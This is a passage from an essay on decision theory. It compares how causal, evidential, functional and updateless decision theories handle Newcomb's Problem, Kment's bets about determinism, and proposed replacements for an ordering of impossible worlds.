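A defender of CDT could switch to the ordering without miracles. If the laws stay the same, yesterday must have been slightly different in the closest world where she raises her arm. P is false in that world, so CDT recommends keeping her arm down. But Kment then changes the bet. The new claim is that the actual state of the universe yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, guarantees that she won't raise her arm. With the laws fixed, this claim has the same truth value whichever act she supposes, and the same calculation favors raising her arm, so each ordering gives the wrong answer for one of the bets.

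FDT seems to handle the original bet better. If the agent supposes that her decision function outputs raising her arm, she can keep the facts about yesterday and the laws fixed and change what follows from them, because her brain computes the function by obeying the laws. P is false under that supposition, so she keeps her arm down. But she has to suppose that the equations of physics have a different solution in her brain, and a critic can ask why their solutions should stay the same everywhere else, as MacAskill asks about arithmetic.

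Some writers have brought impossible worlds into CDT for a similar reason. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism) considered using an account from Nolan on which the closest worlds keep both the past and the laws, even when together they rule out the act. According to Kment, this helps with another of Ahmed's cases, about asserting a law of nature, but CDT needs a separate repair for the bet about yesterday. Joyce, discussing a similar bet, instead held that if the past and the laws settle what an agent does, she has no real choice, so she should deliberate as if they don't.

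Kment replies with a case in which an agent who is nearly certain of determinism can bet on it or against it. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she bets against it to win the $1.

### Kment's alternative

Kment draws a different lesson from Ahmed's bets. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act by considering only possible worlds that match ours in every fact beyond her influence, and should assume that the act is compatible with those facts. In the bet about yesterday, she first assumes that the past and the laws allow her to raise her arm, in which case P is false and she loses $1. Then she assumes that they allow her to keep it down, in which case P is true and she wins $1.

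Kment's rule needs no miracles or impossible worlds. It also changes the verdict in Newcomb's Problem. If the agent is certain that the facts beyond her influence determine her act, the rule gives the same figures as EDT, and she should one-box. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with CDT, so with even odds on what is in box B, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

If she is unsure, the rule takes a weighted average of the two evaluations. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not determinism is true. Under Kment's formula, she should then one-box if she gives determinism even about a 0.2% chance. Few people who have thought about determinism are more than 99.8% confident that it is false.

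The change is also sudden. The values stay at $500,000 and $501,000 as she comes to believe that earlier events fix the chance of her act at 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. They jump only when she becomes certain that earlier events determine her act. Kment accepts the jump and says that it follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that the act is possible given the facts. MacAskill objected to FDT because it produces jumps of this kind, so a CDT defender who adopts Kment's repair can't easily raise the same objection.

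Kment's rule does little to help FDT, however. If the agent is certain of determinism, the rule counts the correlation with the smoking lesion as well as the one with the predictor, just as EDT does.

### Would a shared problem excuse FDT?

If CDT and FDT had exactly the same gap, it could not be a reason to choose CDT over FDT, though it could still be a reason to doubt both. Ahmed uses his bets to argue for EDT, which needs neither an ordering of worlds nor a causal graph. Demski thinks EDT has a related difficulty, because an agent who can prove what she will do has no conditional probabilities for the alternatives.

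Causal decision theory has a smaller gap than FDT. Philosophers still disagree about whether the closest worlds keep the past or the laws, but causal decision theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem either way, because keeping the laws requires only tiny differences in the past, and these need not affect what is in the box. The two orderings lead to different verdicts in bets designed to separate them. When the predictor has only a rough model of the agent, FDT's verdict is unsettled even in Newcomb's Problem, the case its defenders most often use to recommend it.

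FDT's defenders can use the comparison with CDT to answer critics who think a theory needs a complete ordering of worlds before anyone should take it seriously. Gibbard and Harper published their version of CDT a year before Lewis published his ranking, and it already had content because people agreed about what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button. FDT's defenders can claim the same kind of agreement about exact copies, but they would still have to produce it for an agent and a predictor who merely knows her well, whereas Lewis could assume agreement about the cases he ranked.

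## Can functional decision theory be stated without an ordering?

A defender of FDT might hope to do without an ordering of impossible worlds. Several writers have restated the theory without using closeness in its definition. Yudkowsky and Soares were the first to do this, replacing their "true" operator with a dependency graph.

### A graph in place of an ordering

The formula Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to use is this, where P stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for her observations and E(V) for the expected value of the outcome:

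FDT\*(P, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*))

Since they can't define "true", they borrow an operator that Judea Pearl did define, called "do", and give the agent a graph G as a further input:

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

To apply "do", an agent sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, follows the arrows leading out of it, recomputes every variable she reaches, and leaves the others unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for her decision function's output. FDT's formula therefore refers to itself, but this is harmless because the agent can have a variable for her function's output without knowing its value.

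In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's Problem, one arrow runs from the function's output to the act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. In their graph for a CDT agent, the prediction is not downstream of the variable she sets. Suppose we give an FDT agent a graph like the CDT agent's, with an arrow from her function's output to her act but none to the prediction. Let *p* be her probability that box B is full.

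| Arrows from the function's output | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the act and the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |
| To the act only | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-box |

The formula is the same in both rows. It gives definite values once we have a graph, but it doesn't determine which graph to use. Yudkowsky and Soares say they use the simplest models that accurately capture each dilemma. But an accurate graph has an arrow to the prediction exactly when the prediction would differ if the output did, and the critics were asking when that is. We can even derive an ordering from each graph by counting a world as closest if everything downstream of the output follows its usual rules and everything else stays as it is. The first graph then gives the lockstep ordering, and the second gives the fixed-prediction ordering.

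One response is to accept that FDT is a method for drawing graphs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggests that people's decision theories are fine, but that they badly formalise problems involving good predictors. On this view, FDT would clarify such problems, and people could then find the right answer with Pearl's methods or ordinary game theory. This response gives up FDT's claim to rival CDT. It also leaves FDT offering little help with the graph when the predictor's model is rough, which is when people need it.

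### Supposing a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents take one box and others take two, so neither supposition is impossible. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that matters. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to require an FDT agent to keep assuming that she follows FDT, whatever else she supposes, and that they don't explain why.

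Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent has a list of decision functions. She asks how well she would do if she used each of them instead of her own, and does what the best one would do. Her own function, *d*, searches the list but is not on it. They object that Newcomb's predictor predicts *d*. If the agent imagines only that she uses a different function, the predictor still has a model of *d*, and her act no longer matches the prediction. To restore the match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the other function. She is then asking again what would happen if *d* had an output it can't have.

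This argument assumes that the predictor would still have modeled *d* if the agent had used a different function. But the predictor modeled *d* because it was the agent's function. If she had used another function all her life, a competent predictor would have modeled that one, and nothing impossible would have happened. So the argument does not refute Schwarz's version when the predictor studies the agent herself.

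It has more force when the predictor studies only the theory. Suppose everyone in a town follows FDT. A predictor who knows this works out what FDT recommends in Newcomb's Problem, then fills every resident's box if it recommends taking one box and nobody's if it recommends taking both. If one resident had been a different kind of agent, the prediction would have been the same, so on Schwarz's version she should take both boxes. On the original theory she should take one, because the predictor has computed the same function as she has.

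Schwarz could welcome that difference. In Procreation, his version lets the daughter hold her father's choice fixed, so she stays childless and gets a life worth 30 instead of 10. But none of Yudkowsky and Soares's ten voters could then reason that the other nine votes would change with their own.

Like Kocurek's de dicto reading, Schwarz's version still needs an ordering, though only of possible worlds. To get FDT's verdicts in both Newcomb's Problem and the smoking lesion problem, the agent has to imagine her disposition changing early enough for a predictor to detect it, while its causes, such as the lesion, stay the same.

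An experimenter could follow that instruction by changing people's dispositions and seeing whether predictions or cancers change too. It would make FDT much like Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares overlooked Fisher's work. This version of FDT would leave about as much unspecified as CDT does, but it would have to give up FDT's claim that an agent can rely on someone computing the same function even when nothing about the agent influenced that person.

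### Choosing a policy under the prior

Abram Demski thinks the critics should look at updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says that "FDT" was meant as an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and that UDT shows the main idea more concretely. A UDT agent chooses a policy instead of a single act. She picks the policy with the highest expected value under her prior, the probabilities she had before she observed anything.

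MacAskill objected that someone whose prior favored avocado sandwiches would have to order avocado even after tasting both avocado and hummus and finding she preferred hummus. Demski answered that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value under that prior than "order avocado regardless", so she would order hummus.

Demski says that UDT makes perfect sense for single-player extensive-form games, citing the model in cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). Such a game is a tree in which each branch is picked either by chance, with stated probabilities, or by the player, and each path ends in a payoff. If the player can't tell some of her decision points apart, they form an "information set" and her policy has to treat them alike.

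Newcomb's Problem becomes a game of this kind if the predictor runs a simulation:

1. The simulated agent takes one box or two.
2. With probability 0.99 the predictor reads the result correctly, and otherwise misreads it.
3. The predictor fills box B if the reading is "one box".
4. The real agent takes one box or two.

If the agent can't tell whether she is at step 1 or step 4, her policy has to assign the same act to both steps. The policy "take one box" is worth $990,000 and "take both" is worth $11,000. Neither calculation involves anything impossible. The tree assigns a value to every policy, so she can be certain that she will take one box and still work out what the other policy is worth.

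This is real progress, but the values depend on how we draw the tree.

| How the tree represents the prediction | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and real choices in one information set | One-box | $990,000 |
| Simulated and real choices in separate information sets | One-box if simulated, two-box if real | $991,000 |
| A chance event that fills box B with probability *p* | Two-box | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

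Whether the first or second row applies is an ordinary question about what the agent can observe. Choosing between the first and third rows requires deciding whether the prediction changes with her policy. The first row is the obvious choice if the predictor simulates her exactly. If the predictor relies on a rough impression of her character, it is unclear whether to draw that impression as one of her own decision points, a chance event, or a mixture of the two.

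Where the tree is clear, UDT gives a definite recommendation, even in a case that MacAskill considers decisive against FDT. In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. A note tells her that the simulation took Right, so the bomb is in Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Suppose the simulation saw a bomb too, and let *D* be the amount in dollars she would pay to avoid burning. Under the prior, the policy of taking Left when she sees a bomb costs *D* ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, and the policy of taking Right costs $100. So UDT recommends that she take Left, and burn, unless *D* is more than 10²⁶.

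MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell an agent who is certain of the outcomes to pick the best one. Demski compares this agent to a gambler who took excellent odds and complains after losing. He says his analysis needs only a tree and no exotic suppositions, which seems right. But the tree has to specify what the simulation saw. A commenter noted that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, the agent can survive with a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb.

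Demski concedes that UDT in this form does not cover games with several players. It can handle twins in a prisoner's dilemma by treating them as one player who chooses twice from the same information set. But two people who merely reason alike are two players, and the game tree doesn't determine whether the other's policy changes with the agent's. In the discussion under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one participant argues that without an account of which algorithms are similar enough, FDT reduces to "Self-FDT", which cooperates reliably only with exact copies of itself.

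Demski also concedes that the model leaves out uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Both branches of a game are possible if a coin decides between them, but one is impossible if the parity of some digit of π decides. Martín Soto, a researcher quoted in the same discussion, says that a predictor can find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed tails by telling a simulation of her that it did. But if the predictor tells the simulation that an even digit is odd, she may calculate the digit in her head and notice the lie. The predictor would have to alter whichever part of her thinking computes the digit, and Soto sees no principled way to identify that part. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper about problems that involve logical uncertainty, so UDT is well defined mostly where FDT's special difficulty doesn't arise.

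### Replacing the function, or erasing what she knows

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to keep more of the original theory. Suppose the agent's function *f* outputs one-boxing on her input. To consider two-boxing, she finds a similar function *f*′ that outputs two-boxing on that input, and replaces *f* with *f*′ in every process that depends on *f*. The resulting scenario is consistent. Unlike Schwarz's supposition, it changes copies that have no causal connection with her, so twins who acquired *f* independently still cooperate. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor's model also runs *f*′ in this scenario, so box B is probably empty, and she therefore takes one box.

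The method leaves two things unspecified. Leong describes the required similarities between *f* and *f*′ as "as of yet unstated", and whoever uses the method has to list the processes in which to replace *f* with *f*′. Exact copies of *f* are easy to list. But a rough model of *f* computes some other function *g*, so *f*′ can't simply replace *g*. The user has to choose a new function for the model too, and the choice depends on how closely the user thinks *g* follows *f*.

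Leong also describes the method as erasing information. Suppose box B is transparent, the agent sees $1,000,000 in it, and the predictor is perfect. Only one-boxing is then consistent with everything she knows, so she has nothing to compare it with. If she erases her knowledge of what she will choose and of the box being full, she can compare agents who take one box and find it full with agents who take both and find it empty, and she takes one box. But if she still knew the box was full and erased the predictor's accuracy instead, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both. Leong calls the first erasure natural and leaves general techniques to future work. Until there is a rule for what to erase, that choice determines which scenarios are compared, as an ordering would.

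On this account, what an agent has learned partly determines what depends on her choice. Leong imagines a predictor who knows that two people will both choose A if each hears either "the other will choose A" or "the other will choose the same as you". Someone who hears the first sentence should treat the other's choice as settled, and someone who hears the second should treat it as changing with her own. If the two hear different sentences, only one of them should treat the other's choice as depending on her own. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to discover such dependence by observation and experiment, as scientists discover causes, but Leong gives up that hope.

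*Contaminated Worlds Theory* is much more drastic. Its agent discards every supposition from which she can prove anything at all, so she never compares outcomes and needs no ordering. In Newcomb's Problem, she does whatever her function already outputs, and she would go through the same steps even if box B could hold only $1. The proposal therefore abandons FDT's central instruction to pick the output with the best results.

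### Committing in advance

An agent might also ask what she would have wanted to commit to. Even a CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction, and Schwarz grants in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that she should.

Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026, generalises this. The agent commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, including in situations she has never thought of. CDT or EDT can still determine which acts are rational, while she does roughly what FDT recommends. MacAskill had earlier proposed a similar theory, a "global" form of CDT that evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. Global CDT can count defecting in a prisoner's dilemma as the right act and a cooperator as the right sort of person to be.

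If the agent makes her commitment before the prediction, commitment theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem by ordinary causal reasoning. But if the predictor acted before she was born, she has to ask what else would have been different if she had made an earlier commitment, which she could not have done. The prediction presumably would have been different if the predictor simulated her, but it would not have been if the predictor used her parents' eye color. Commitment theory therefore needs the same judgements that FDT needs.

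Which commitments are good also depends on what the agent expects to meet. Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but committed one-boxers usually find the opaque box empty. Suppose the demon and the predictor are both right 99% of the time:

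| | Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Committed to two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem | $11,000 | $991,000 |

If she will face exactly one of the two, she should commit to one-boxing only if Newcomb's Problem is at least very slightly more likely than the other. Schwarz thinks we can't tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthiness every day and that vengeful demons are rare. This is sensible, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on how often people meet each kind of predictor.

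Commitment theory gives up the claim that one-boxing is the rational choice when the boxes arrive. In Schwarz's view, an agent who has really bound herself is carrying out a plan at that point rather than making a choice.

### Pragmatic FDT

The most detailed attempt to do without impossible worlds is in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, also from July 2026. It gives the agent four steps:

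1. Work out what CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. Search for parts of the world whose inputs and outputs match those of her own decision process, up to relabelling.
3. For each match, find the best policy on the assumption that the matching process follows it too, and weight the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it beats CDT's expected utility. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

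A match can be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer but have little else in common. So the rule can apply to some predictors who do not run a full simulation.

In Newcomb's Problem, let *w* be the probability that the predictor's model matches the agent, and let *p* be the probability that box B is full in the CDT calculation. The two values to compare are

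EU(one-boxing) = *w* × $990,000 + (1 − *w*) × *p* × $1,000,000

EU(CDT's choice) = $1,000 + *p* × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *w* × (0.99 − *p*) is more than 0.001. If *p* is 0.01, she should one-box even if she thinks there is only a 0.2% chance that the match is real. But if *p* is 0.99, she should take both boxes even if she is certain of the match, because she can expect $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing. And an agent who knows that she one-boxes against good simulators has good reason to set *p* at 0.99.

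The four steps don't determine which *p* to use. The obvious repair is to calculate CDT's expected utility as if the predictor had foreseen that she would follow CDT, which makes *p* 0.01. That gives the intended verdict, but it still uses the lockstep ordering to determine how full the box would be if she took both.

In a footnote, the post acknowledges that an agent who has found a match behaves as if she had a "do" operator that sets her own policy and its counterpart together. It also mentions that rewarding her for choosing her second-best option defeats the rule. Its main defense is that engineers and ordinary people already have good ways to check whether two processes match, such as comparing code or trying many inputs to see if the outputs ever differ. These checks can justify treating a simulation as a match without any theory of impossible worlds.

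However, this makes the verdict depend on how well the agent searches. If two people face the same predictor with the same evidence, and the first notices a match that the second misses, the first should take one box and the second should take both. The post accepts this, and also that an agent who finds no match should follow CDT, the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to replace.
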